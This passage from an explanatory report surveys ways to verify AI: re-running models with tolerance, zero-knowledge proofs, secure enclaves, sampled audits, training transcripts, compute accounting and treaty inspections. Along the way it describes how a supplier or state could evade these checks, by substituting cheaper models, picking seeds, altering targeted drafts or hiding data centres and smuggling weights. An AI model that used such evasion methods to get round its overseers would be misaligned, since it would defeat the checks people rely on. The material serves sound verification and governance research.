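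Usually the difference is too small to matter. But if two words have almost the same score, it can change which one the model writes, and everything after that word may then differ. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent a large Qwen model the same request 1,000 times. The model always chose its top-scoring word but still produced 80 different answers.

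Thinking Machines Lab also showed that engineers can remove much of this variation by rewriting the software to keep the order of each sum fixed. An auditor with the same model, software and type of chip can then demand an exact match. But commercial services often use several kinds of chip and their own modified software, so a fair test of them has to tolerate the differences these cause without being so loose that a cheaper model passes.

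### Re-running with a tolerance

Karvonen and colleagues' method, Token-DiFR, relies on how models choose tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position, the model gives every possible token *i* a score *ℓ<sub>i</sub>*. The software then adds random noise *g<sub>i</sub>*, multiplied by a setting called the temperature, *T*, and picks the token with the highest total, *ℓ<sub>i</sub>* + *Tg<sub>i</sub>*. A number called the seed determines the noise, so anyone who has the seed can reproduce the noise exactly, and only the scores can differ between two honest runs.

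The check has four steps.

1. The verifier runs the agreed weights over the file and the supplier's finished draft together. This gives the scores at every position at once, and often handles text three to five times as fast as writing it would.
2. At each position, the verifier adds the noise from the shared seed and finds the token *v* that it would have picked.
3. It compares *v* with the supplier's token *t* by calculating δ = (*ℓ<sub>v</sub>* + *Tg<sub>v</sub>*) − (*ℓ<sub>t</sub>* + *Tg<sub>t</sub>*). If the tokens are the same, δ is zero.
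4. It caps extreme values, averages δ over many tokens and compares the average with those from honest runs.

Suppose the verifier's totals are 8.42 for "resigned", 8.41 for "left" and 3.10 for "was". If the supplier wrote "left", δ is 0.01, which rounding could explain. If it wrote "was", δ is 5.32, too large for rounding to explain. The verifier calculates the totals for each word from the supplier's preceding text, so one harmless difference does not invalidate the comparisons at later words.

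Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three open-weight models of 8 to 30 billion weights, using about a million tokens from each of nine setups per model. Some setups ran the model as specified but on different chips or software. Others departed from the specification in one way, such as storing the weights in 4 bits instead of 16, which takes about a quarter of the memory but loses some accuracy. Token-DiFR detected the 4-bit models within 300 tokens, with an AUC (area under the curve) above 0.999, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Subtler changes, such as storing the model's working memory in 8 bits, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

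It also resisted a trick that defeats simpler tests. A verifier without the seed can measure how likely the correct model was to write the supplier's tokens. But a supplier using a compressed model can adjust the temperature until the average likelihood looks right, and this simpler test then does little better than guessing.

The verifier needs the model's weights to run the test. Anyone can check a company that serves an open-weight model, but the benefits supplier keeps its weights private, so only the supplier or an auditor it trusts with them could do this. The supplier must also accept seeds from its customers and disclose how its software picks tokens. Without a shared seed, a verifier can set the temperature to zero, which removes the randomness, but a dishonest supplier could use the right model only for those requests.

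Somebody also has to decide what counts as the same model. Without any tampering, one widely used software package gave differences about as large as those from the 8-bit working memory. Karvonen and colleagues left it out of their main honest group and concluded that customers must choose what they will accept. The authority's contract should therefore name the permitted software and precision as well as the weights.

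Even a strict tolerance gives a dishonest supplier a little freedom. In honest runs, more than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly, and the rest usually had only two or three plausible candidates. If one of those tokens decides between an award and a refusal, the supplier could choose the refusal and blame rounding.

A second method, Activation-DiFR, needs fewer tokens and no shared seed. The supplier records a short fingerprint of the model's activations as it generates text, and the verifier recomputes it. Two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit compression. A supplier using a cheaper model would have to run the expensive one too in order to fake the fingerprints, so it would save no money. But the supplier could take any text, run the correct model over it and submit valid fingerprints, so the method can't detect whether the output was edited.

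If an auditor can't access the weights when it runs its checks, it may be able to use a watermark. In *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) give each model a secret list of words and train a small add-on that makes the model use those words slightly more often when it summarises its reasoning. The auditor counts the words in a summary and checks whether the count fits the model the provider claims to be using. The method reliably caught swaps between model families and sizes, but heavy rewriting weakened the signal. It also covers only the summary, so a provider could have the right model write the summary and a cheaper one write the answer.

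### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

A zero-knowledge proof would let the claimant's lawyer check the supplier's claim without seeing the weights or trusting an auditor. The supplier proves that the weights behind *c*, applied to this file with this seed, give this draft. Checking takes little computation because the proof encodes the calculation so that any error shows up almost everywhere, and the verifier needs to look in only a few places.

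The encoding uses polynomials. Two different straight lines, such as 3*X* + 2 and 5*X* − 4, meet at no more than one point, here *X* = 3. In general, two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at no more than *d* points. The supplier writes the model's calculation as a long list of equations and turns them into polynomials that are identical only if every equation holds. The supplier commits to these polynomials before the verifier picks a random point at which to compare them. If the degree is a billion and the verifier chooses from 2¹²⁸ numbers, a false claim passes with probability below one in 10²⁹.

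The supplier mixes in random numbers so that the values it reveals disclose nothing about the weights. In many systems, the supplier also hashes everything it has committed to and uses the result as the random point, instead of having the verifier choose one. The supplier can't know this point before it commits. Anyone can then check the proof at any time without contacting the supplier.

The difficulty is how long the proof takes to make. Karvonen and colleagues cite zkLLM, a 2024 system that took 986 seconds to commit to a model of 13 billion weights and 803 seconds to prove one forward pass, which is one run of the input through all the model's layers. ZKTorch, a 2025 system designed for many kinds of model, took 2,646 seconds per token for a model of 7 billion weights.

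A model normally needs one forward pass for each token it writes. At 803 seconds each, the proofs for a 2,000-token draft would take more than 18 days. That estimate may be too high, because a supplier might prove one pass over the finished text, which is how Token-DiFR checks it, instead of 2,000. But many commercial models have far more than 13 billion weights, so their proofs would probably take longer.

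These timings are from 2024 and 2025, so a buyer should ask for current ones on a model of the size it uses. In *IMMACULATE*, Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) still consider such proofs impractical for commercial services. One reason is that the proofs require exact arithmetic, so existing systems run the model in whole numbers, which is inefficient on modern GPUs. The proof therefore covers a rounded version of the original model, and an authority that tested the original has to test the rounded version too.

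Proving time matters less if the authority wants proofs only for disputed decisions. A proof that takes hours is impractical for each of thousands of routine drafts, but it fits within an appeal that takes months.

### Secure enclaves and attestation

A secure enclave is a protected part of a chip that runs code the chip's operator cannot read or alter. It can produce an attestation, which is a signed statement of what software is running. This kind of evidence takes much less computation to produce.

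1. When the enclave starts, the chip hashes the software loaded into it.
2. That software loads the weights, hashes them and stops if the result differs from *c*.
3. The software creates a signing key that never leaves the enclave. The chip signs the software's hash and the matching public key, using a secret key that its manufacturer installed.
4. The authority checks the chip's signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the software's hash with the version it has approved.
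5. The enclave signs each draft together with a hash of the claimant's file and the instructions.

The final step links a particular draft to a particular file. Without it, the supplier could show a genuine attestation for one machine and send drafts from another. The authority also needs someone to read the approved software, because an attestation is still valid when the program has a hidden flaw. After every update, the authority has to approve a new hash.

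Guo and colleagues cite an overhead of about 20 percent for enclaves on Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU, which is far less than the overhead of a zero-knowledge proof. But only certain Nvidia GPUs have this feature, and a provider that uses Google's, Amazon's or Huawei's AI chips might have to redesign its systems at great expense.

Apple has used attestation in its Private Cloud Compute service since 2024. An iPhone sends a request to one of Apple's AI servers only if the server can show that it is running software Apple has published for inspection. Apple designs the chips and runs the service, so customers still have to trust Apple not to misuse the chips' secret keys. A benefits supplier using Nvidia's chips would find it harder to cheat because it would need Nvidia's help or a hardware flaw.

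The supplier also has the machine in its own building, and someone with enough skill and physical access to a chip may be able to extract its keys or interfere with its memory. The importance of this risk depends on who might attack. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways to govern models in use, including methods of verification, and finds that 15 rely on technology already in commercial production, but none is adequate when a highly capable state runs the model. Enclaves are therefore a reasonable safeguard against a supplier trying to cut costs, but they provide only weak evidence between rival governments.

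### Proving a random sample

Guo and colleagues reduce the work of proving which model produced an answer by requiring proof for only a few requests. They assume that a dishonest provider wants to save or make money and must cheat on many requests to gain much.

In the IMMACULATE system, the provider first publishes a commitment to the full-precision model. For each request, the provider records the scores used to choose each token and sends a hash of this record with the answer. An auditor sends requests that look like any customer's. After receiving an answer, the auditor identifies itself and demands a proof, so the provider can't reserve a better model for known auditors. The proof shows how far the recorded scores are from those the committed model would have given for the same text. The auditor flags the request if the scores for too many tokens differ by too much.

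The distance for each token is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one set of next-token probabilities into the other. When Guo and colleagues ran a Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights honestly, in 16 bits, the distance exceeded 0.1 for 0.017 percent of tokens. It exceeded 0.1 for 1.7 percent of tokens when they ran the model in 8 bits, and for 11 percent when they substituted a model with 8 billion weights.

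The auditor needs a strict threshold for flagging a request, since a false alarm would mean accusing an honest company of fraud. With a threshold meant to flag fewer than one honest request in 100,000, the system flagged 1.3 to 10.3 percent of requests answered by 8-bit models, depending on the model and the type of question. It flagged 42 to 99 percent of those answered by a smaller substitute. The false-alarm rate is an extrapolation, because the researchers ran only thousands of requests and saw no false alarms.

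A low detection rate can be good enough if the auditor checks many requests. Suppose the provider cheats on a share α of requests, and a proof exposes each cheated request with probability *d*. One audit then exposes cheating with probability α*d*, and *N* audits all miss it with probability (1 − α*d*)<sup>*N*</sup>. To keep the chance of missing it down to η, the auditor needs

*N* = log η / log(1 − α*d*).

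If the provider cheats on 10 percent of requests and a proof catches 1 percent of those, then α*d* = 0.001. For 95 percent confidence, η is 0.05 and *N* is about 3,000. The other rows below use the same formula and confidence level.

| How often the provider cheats | Cheated requests that a proof exposes | Audits needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 request in 10 | 1% | about 3,000 |
| 1 request in 10 | 42% | about 70 |
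| 1 request in a million | 1% | about 300 million |
| 1 request in a million | 100% | about 3 million |

Under the formula, a single flagged request counts as proof of cheating. Guo and colleagues would tolerate up to three flags a day to protect honest providers. Under that rule, an auditor making 3,000 audits a day would have about a one in three chance of catching this cheat on a given day, but would almost certainly catch it within a month.

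Keeping the records slowed an honest provider by 1 percent or less. Making a proof took 400 to 900 times as long as answering the request. That hardly matters for a company that answers billions of requests a day, but it would matter to a supplier that runs a separate copy of its model for the benefits authority and drafts, say, 200,000 decisions a year. If each proof took 400 times as long as a draft, 3,000 proofs would use as much machine time as 1.2 million drafts, or six years of the supplier's drafting.

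Guo and colleagues' prototype made its proofs inside an Intel enclave, although they present their method as needing no trusted hardware. Their approach is still easier to adopt than enclaves on every GPU, because the provider needs only a few machines with Intel enclaves. Replacing the enclave with zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need to trust Intel, but it would require far more computation, and they give no timing for that version.

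### One altered draft

Sampling is bad at detecting rare or targeted alterations, which are the kind a claimant might fear. If the supplier has altered one draft out of 200,000, an auditor who picks drafts at random has to check 190,000 of them for a 95 percent chance of including it. IMMACULATE's auditor does even worse because it checks only requests it sends itself, never a real claimant's. If the supplier alters a draft only when a certain name appears in the file, α, the share of requests altered, is zero for the auditor's requests, and no number of audits will detect the alteration. Guo and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the supplier cheats on at least 10 percent of requests and only for financial gain.

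The authority can deal with this by demanding a proof for any draft that a claimant disputes and for a random sample of the others. It would have to keep the file, the draft and the hash that came with it, and the supplier would have to keep its record of scores until the deadline for appeals passes. Guo and colleagues estimate that this record takes about one kilobyte per token, even for the largest open-weight models. At 1,000 tokens per draft, a year's records would take about 200 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

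Such a proof would probably reveal a hidden instruction that changed the draft, because the recorded scores would differ from those the committed model gives for the file alone. Guo and colleagues did not test this, and a supplier willing to spend extra money might be able to forge the record.

A simpler way for the supplier to cheat is to pick the seed. Suppose the model drafts an award in 19 runs out of 20 and a refusal in the other. The supplier can try new seeds until it gets a refusal, which takes 20 attempts on average, and then deliver that draft with a valid proof. A zero-knowledge proof or an enclave would not prevent this unless it also controlled the seed. The authority should choose the seed itself, or require the supplier to derive it from a hash of the claimant's file, and should count only the first run.

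### What these proofs assume about cryptography

Commitments, proofs and attestations are only as reliable as the mathematics behind them. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that each company's researchers had independently discovered flaws in some of the cryptography used on the internet while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so correcting a programming error would not remove them. According to the companies, the flaws pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency, which are designed to withstand future quantum computers.

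OpenAI and Anthropic did not name any algorithm. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, reports that the government has not identified the affected standards either, and that neither the companies nor the government have disclosed whether the flaws weaken the standards or break them completely. The secrecy is reasonable, since details could help attackers before the vulnerable systems are replaced, but it means outsiders have to trust the companies' assurance that there is no immediate threat. Three US government bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), support that assurance to some extent. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, quotes them as seeing no "immediate and widespread threat", although they asked industry to upgrade quickly.

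Some of the public alarm came from confusing this disclosure with separate research that Anthropic had published a few days earlier. It concerns lattices, the regular grids of points on which several of NIST's post-quantum standards rely. Anthropic found a quantum method that would, in theory, weaken some lattice problems as they grow larger. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of cryptographers, explains that the new attack needs vastly more computation against the current standards than older attacks do, and those are already far beyond practical reach. The group expects the attack to improve, but still recommends continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography.

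The methods for checking a model's answers do not all rely on the same mathematics.

| Evidence | What a forger would have to do | What usually makes that hard |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment to the weights | Find two files with the same hash | The hash function |
| Zero-knowledge proof, compact type | Solve a problem about points on an elliptic curve | Elliptic curves, which a large quantum computer could break |
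| Zero-knowledge proof, hash-based type | Defeat the hash function | The hash function; these proofs are usually larger |
| Attestation from an enclave | Forge the chip's or manufacturer's signature | Often elliptic curves; post-quantum signatures are a possible replacement |
| Re-running with a tolerance | Find two files with the same hash | The hash function behind the commitment |

IMMACULATE needs a secure hash function for its records, plus whatever protects the enclave or proof system it uses. No public information shows which rows of the table, if any, the December findings affect.

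If one of these foundations failed, the main danger would be forgery. Someone who could forge a chip's signature could make any computer appear to be an approved enclave. A proof made before anyone knew how to forge it would still be good evidence, but only if its date were certain, and an attack found in secret is hard to date. The weights would not necessarily leak, because some zero-knowledge proofs hide their secrets even from an attacker with unlimited computing power.

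CIRG recommends combining schemes that rest on different mathematics and designing systems so that any one scheme can be replaced quickly. The benefits supplier could sign each draft with both an elliptic-curve signature and a post-quantum one, so that a forger would have to break both. If the authority also keeps the files, seeds and drafts, and the supplier keeps the old weights, the supplier can prove an old decision again with a newer system.

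Hardware is harder to replace than proof software, which a supplier can change in an update. A chip gets its secret signing key at the factory and may be unable to use a new kind of signature. In December 2026, the NSA advised operators of national security systems to identify equipment that they cannot update. An authority that plans to rely on attestation should ask whether the supplier's chips can switch to post-quantum signatures before it signs the contract.

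## Checking how a model was trained and what else is running

Suppose the supplier promises the benefits authority that it has never trained a model on claimants' files. The promise is true only if the model now drafting decisions came from the training run the supplier described, which used other data, and the supplier has not secretly trained a second model on the files. A proof that certain weights produced a draft supports neither claim, because it does not show where the weights came from or what else the supplier has trained.

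The supplier can support the claim about its current model with records of a single training run. To show that there was no other run, it has to account for everything its chips did.

Rival states would face the same two tasks if they agreed to limit AI development. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists four ways to cheat on such an agreement. An operator could describe a run falsely, or describe it honestly and hope nobody notices that it breaks a rule. It could also use a known data centre for secret work, or build a secret one. A cheat will pick whichever method inspectors are worst at catching, so even excellent checks on declared runs achieve little if hidden data centres are easy to build.

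### Recording a training run

A training transcript is a record detailed enough for someone else to repeat any part of the training. Repeating all of it would take as much computing as the original run, as Shavit (2023) points out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* The usual solution is to repeat only a few randomly chosen parts. This idea comes from proof-of-learning, a method that lets a developer show that it trained a model itself.

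1. Before training, the developer publishes commitments to the data, the code and the settings. It also agrees with the verifier on a source of random numbers for the starting weights and the order of the data.
2. During training, the developer regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights at that moment. The training between one checkpoint, *W<sub>i</sub>*, and the next, *W<sub>i+1</sub>*, is a segment.
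3. The developer publishes hashes of the checkpoints as it goes, so that it cannot alter them later.
4. Once the hashes are public, a random draw selects the segments to check.
5. For each of these, the verifier loads *W<sub>i</sub>*, runs the committed code on the committed data and gets its own result, *W′<sub>i+1</sub>*.
6. The verifier divides the distance between the two results, ‖*W′<sub>i+1</sub>* − *W<sub>i+1</sub>*‖, by the distance the weights moved during the segment, ‖*W<sub>i+1</sub>* − *W<sub>i</sub>*‖.

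Rounding differences produce a small ratio for an honest segment, but the ratio is much larger if the developer used other data or never did the calculation.

A checkpoint of a large model can fill a terabyte or more, so storing checkpoints is a practical problem. *SciCheck* (2026) reduces the storage needed by checking one epoch, or pass through the data, at a time. The developer combines the epoch's checkpoints into a single hash and publishes it. A number generated only after publication, such as the hash of the next block in a blockchain, then determines which segments will be checked. The developer keeps those segments and deletes the rest.

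The number of segments to check depends on how much a developer might fake. If 5 percent of a run's 1,000 segments are false, checking 60 gives about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, and the verifier repeats only 6 percent of the training. But if one segment is false, the same check has only a 6 percent chance of finding it. A single false segment can matter a great deal, because a developer might use it to join the records of two unrelated runs and pass them off as one.

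*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes tests that take little enough compute for a verifier to apply them to every segment of a training run. One test checks for sudden jumps in the weights. Another checks whether each checkpoint remembers the data it was reportedly trained on last, since models remember recent training examples best.

### What a transcript proves

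If the checks succeed, the verifier has good evidence that the declared data and code produced the final weights. The verifier can also estimate the training compute from the same record. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per weight for each token of data, so a model with 100 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the last checkpoint also matches the commitment for the model in service, the authority knows that this run produced the model drafting its decisions.

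A transcript covers only the training it records, so if the supplier started from another company's open-weight model, it leaves out the data that model was trained on. A transcript can also be accurate when the training data was poisoned or stolen, so somebody still has to examine the data behind the commitment. Using agreed random numbers does block one version of the undetectable backdoor that Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues described, in which the trainer tampers only with the random numbers.

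The evidence also falls short of proof. Shavit notes that researchers found ways to fool the original proof-of-learning checks, and Baker and colleagues warn that the newer tests have had only limited trials and might fail against new attacks. Developers also now do much of their training by reinforcement learning, in which the model often generates its own training examples. One of the strongest defences depends on fixing the order of the examples in advance, which is impossible when the model generates them during training.

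### Adding up the computing

To look for undeclared runs, a verifier can estimate how much computing a data centre did and subtract what its operator declared. This is compute accounting:

unexplained computing = chips × top speed × utilisation × time − declared computing

Utilisation is the chips' actual speed as a share of their top speed. It is usually well below 100 percent because chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

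Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second. Over 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, the operator declares 2.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

| Utilisation | Computing done | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | none |
| 40% | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 0.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 45% | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 0.7 × 10²⁵ |

If the verifier knows only that utilisation was between 35 and 45 percent, it cannot tell an honest operator from one that hid a run of 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Such a run would be below the EU's threshold for systemic risk but seven times the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

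The uncertainty grows with the number of chips. For a million chips over the same 90 days, one percentage point of utilisation is 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations, enough for seven runs above the EU's threshold.

Utilisation is also hard to estimate. Baker and colleagues report that it ranges from below 1 percent to about 90 percent, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. To be safe, the verifier should assume the highest figure the operator could plausibly have reached. But then an honest operator with inefficient software appears to have spare computing power. The verifier could help that operator improve its software, although between rival states this would mean giving useful technology to a competitor.

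Compute accounting also depends on the declared runs being real. An operator could declare work it never did and use the compute time for something else, so the verifier needs transcripts or similar evidence that the declared work was done too.

### Chips that nobody declared

Compute accounting cannot cover chips the verifier does not know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a secret data centre has to be before inspectors are likely to miss it. It measures size by the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power.

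| Size in H100s | Power use | How it looks from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling equipment unusually large for the building |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units |

Satellites can usually find a site of 10,000 chips if nobody has tried to hide it. That figure comes from a single study using public images, and intelligence agencies may do better. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. The sites that satellites miss can be large enough to pass 10²⁵ operations. At 40 percent utilisation, 10,000 chips like those in the example above would do so in about a month, and 1,000 in under ten months.

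However, hiding a data centre can create new witnesses. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines the possibility of hiding one under water. Baker and colleagues point out that a government doing this might have to hire one of the few companies with experience of building there, whose staff could report the project.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favours tracking chips over searching for buildings. New chips are fairly easy to track because few companies can make them. TSMC produces almost all the most advanced ones, and only ASML sells the machines needed to make them. Chips already sold are harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They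 expect further work to trace many of the rest but leave about a million unaccounted for. Developers are also getting better at training one model across many small sites, which makes each site harder to notice.

### Evidence from hardware

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each a kind of evidence that could in principle cover all four ways to cheat. Three layers rely on hardware and three on people.

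**On-chip features.** An AI chip could keep signed records of the code and data it processes, using protected hardware similar to a secure enclave. These records would give the most direct view of the chip's work and could expose both falsely described and undeclared runs. Basic versions are already on sale, but Baker and colleagues doubt that they would withstand attacks by a determined government. In 2024, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's security features of this kind. Manufacturers often cannot repair such flaws after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

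Chips that reliably count their own operations would make compute accounting much more precise. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that the H100 already has counters, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, not to resist tampering. The paper cites an estimate that secure counters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

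**Network taps.** A tap records data passing between chips, or into and out of a data centre, and can reveal traffic that does not fit the declared work. Taps between chips would reveal the most, but engineers would have to redesign some of the hardware around them. Taps at the edge of a data centre are easier to add.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes a design for a device at the edge of an AI cluster. Glass splitters divide the light in the optical fibres, so each side can watch the other's equipment without interfering with it. The device needs random numbers, which either side could use to hide messages if it chose them alone. Each side therefore commits to a secret number, then both reveal their numbers and the device combines them.

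Nobody had tested the design in hardware when the paper appeared in June 2026. It would detect an operator taking the results of secret work out of the building, but not the work itself, and it fails if the results can leave by a route it doesn't monitor. The largest known gap comes from the small variations that a verifier must tolerate when it re-runs a model to check its answers. In the worst case, an operator with 200,000 chips could use those variations to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

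Analog sensors, which measure power, heat or electromagnetic signals, can reveal that a data centre did more work than it declared. Power meters are ordinary equipment, but researchers do not yet know how to convert power readings into a reliable count of operations, because the energy used per operation changes with the type of work, the temperature and the speed of the chip. According to Ansari, software can recognise AI training from power use and similar signals with 95 percent accuracy when operators cooperate. Nobody has systematically tested it on operators who try to disguise their work.

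### Evidence from people

Large AI projects are hard to keep secret because they involve so many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 credited contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini.

**Whistleblowers.** Staff can report secret runs, false declarations and hidden sites. A whistleblower programme needs no new technology, so governments could start one soon. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring a government to send its researchers on regular visits to a building the verifier controls, because it may monitor their phones and computers. During these visits, they could read the declarations about their own work and point out anything false. All visits would be the same length, so that nobody could tell who had reported something. The programme would be weakest against a small, loyal team whose members each know only part of the project, and such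 a team becomes easier to assemble as AI does more of the engineering.

**Interviews.** Inspectors can also question staff who don't want to reveal anything, since people who have agreed on a false story may still contradict one another. Interviews are well established in other fields and could begin quickly, but well-rehearsed liars may go undetected. Baker and colleagues advise against developing better lie detectors because governments could abuse them.

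National intelligence agencies can spy without the other side's permission and are well suited to finding hidden data centres. They have decades of experience, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from them. But other countries cannot easily check an agency's claims, and countries without strong agencies would have to rely on rivals such as the United States and China to expose each other.

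Baker and colleagues describe the six layers as largely independent. If each had an even chance of missing a violation and they were fully independent, all six would miss only one violation in 64. But a loyal team could defeat both interviews and whistleblower programmes, and a compromised computer could spoil the analysis of both taps and sensors. If the three hardware layers always failed as one group, and the three that rely on people as another, one violation in four would go undetected. Combining the two groups still helps, because tampering with hardware requires people who might reveal it.

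### How much of this exists

Scher and Thiergart concluded in 2024 that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of research. They were still hopeful, because physical access can often replace missing technology. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips, install cameras and restrict the connections between chips. For example, the chips in a group of 128 might exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with anything outside the group. The slow connection would be enough to send text answers to users, but not to train a model efficiently with other groups. The 2025 draft treaty includes restrictions of this kind.

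Ansari found in April 2026 that the hardware most useful for treaties was also the least developed. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could already control declared chips, since they could cut a site's power as a last resort. Their conclusion covers only technical feasibility, and a government might well refuse to let foreign inspectors switch off its data centres.

A few teams have gone beyond proposals and built equipment. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic showed that organisations can inspect code together and then run it on their private data without revealing the data to one another. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) thinks the underlying technology is good enough for commercial models but would not rely on it to protect state secrets from a major power.

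Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two further projects. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is combining network taps with Karvonen and colleagues' re-running method on a rack of Nvidia chips. Lucid Computing, a startup, operates a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment. That team controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes, which makes its results more credible than a company's own demonstration. Both projects are small, so even good results would not show whether the methods work for 100,000 chips.

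In July 2026, researchers at leading AI companies signed a letter warning that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools (Fortune, 2026).

### What rival states would have to agree on

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). They also began a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Inspections would require much more trust than either step. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by American, Chinese and other researchers, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that verification could let the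 two countries cooperate on a wider range of risks.

Both sides would need to trust the same devices. A sensor built by the inspecting state might contain a hidden transmitter, and one built by the inspected state might give false readings. Baker and colleagues suggest that the two sides use a simple, published design and take apart a random sample of the finished devices. Nuclear arms control offers a precedent for the visits, with the host country's staff accompanying inspectors throughout.

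Inspections could also leak secrets. To repeat part of a training run, a verifier needs the weights, data and code that a developer most wants to protect. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes a neutral data centre that both sides oversee. The developer publishes commitments while it trains the model and later brings the files to the centre. Computers there check the files against the commitments, run the tests and release only the results.

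The inspectors may need secrecy too, because a test of whether a model can help with biological weapons may itself contain dangerous knowledge. Reporting only "pass" or "fail" reveals almost nothing about the model, but it also gives the two sides little to discuss when the model fails.

Some findings will be ambiguous. If inspectors run 1,000 checks a month and each has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm, an honest country will set off about ten a month. Without an agreed procedure, each side could interpret these in whatever way suited it. Baker and colleagues suggest a series of increasingly severe responses:

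1. Ask for an explanation, ideally through a permanent commission of experts from both sides.
2. Investigate the suspicious site or activity more closely.
3. Inspect material that would normally stay secret, such as code.
4. Have some or all of the chips switched off during the investigation.
5. Impose part of the agreed penalty.

Shutting down a large data centre would be very expensive, so a state might raise false suspicions to slow down a rival. The agreement should therefore state how much evidence is needed before anyone can demand a shutdown.

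Even perfect compliance with a rule may not prevent the danger it was written for. Better training methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability, so a model trained below a compute limit may become as dangerous as one that was once above it. A safety test can also miss a dangerous ability. Baker and colleagues accept that verification probably cannot keep a particular ability out of reach forever. They see its role as ensuring that governments understand the newest systems and have time to prepare defences before others can build similar systems.

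### The power of the verifier

Verification is meant to keep powerful developers in check, but it could give similar power to whoever runs it. A body that receives declarations from every large developer would know more about the industry than any company does, and could leak secrets to companies it favours. A government could use the same monitoring to obstruct critics or commercial rivals.

The danger is greater if the equipment can also stop the work it observes. Some proposals would make chips slow down or stop unless they regularly receive a digital licence. That would enforce a treaty automatically, but whoever issued the licences could disable another country's data centres during an unrelated dispute.

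Baker and colleagues acknowledge that verification could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and centralise power. They propose several guardrails:

- Monitor only work that uses thousands of AI chips for months.
- Analyse declarations on secure computers that release little more than the result.
- Let inspectors see every licence without being able to refuse one.
- Require several parties to approve any enforcement action.
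- Limit what inspectors may ask staff to agreed subjects.

Separating observation from enforcement deals with the worst abuse, and states could do it from the start. The limit on scale matters most to ordinary users but will be the hardest to keep, because inspectors will want to monitor smaller amounts of computing as these become dangerous. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of proposals, the 2025 draft treaty would begin monitoring at the equivalent of 16 H100s. By Baker and colleagues' figures, that is the computing power of about 50 high-end gaming cards.

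Governments also concentrate power when they control AI without verification. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to whole countries, which affects harmless buyers along with military ones. If American officials could check how foreign buyers use the chips, they could allow more sales.

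## Deciding whether control should be spread

A government that could use treaty inspections to disable a rival's data centres would have great power over AI, and so would a company whose model everyone depended on. Some people conclude that no single party should have so much control. Others reply that the more parties control dangerous AI, the more likely one of them is to cause a disaster. The two sides often mean different arrangements by "spreading control", and in a simple example the risk under one arrangement is more than 500 times the risk under the other.

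Three providers already account for about 88 percent of the AI that American businesses build into their own software, according to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026). The article comes from an employee of Reflection, which develops open-weight models and would gain if customers left those providers. But Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has also expressed worry about a few powerful companies dominating AI, according to TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'*.

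Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, wants to take AI away from "oligarchs". Nationalisation would transfer their power to the government without spreading it, unless Congress, the courts or some other body could overrule whoever ran the companies.

### What can go wrong with one controller

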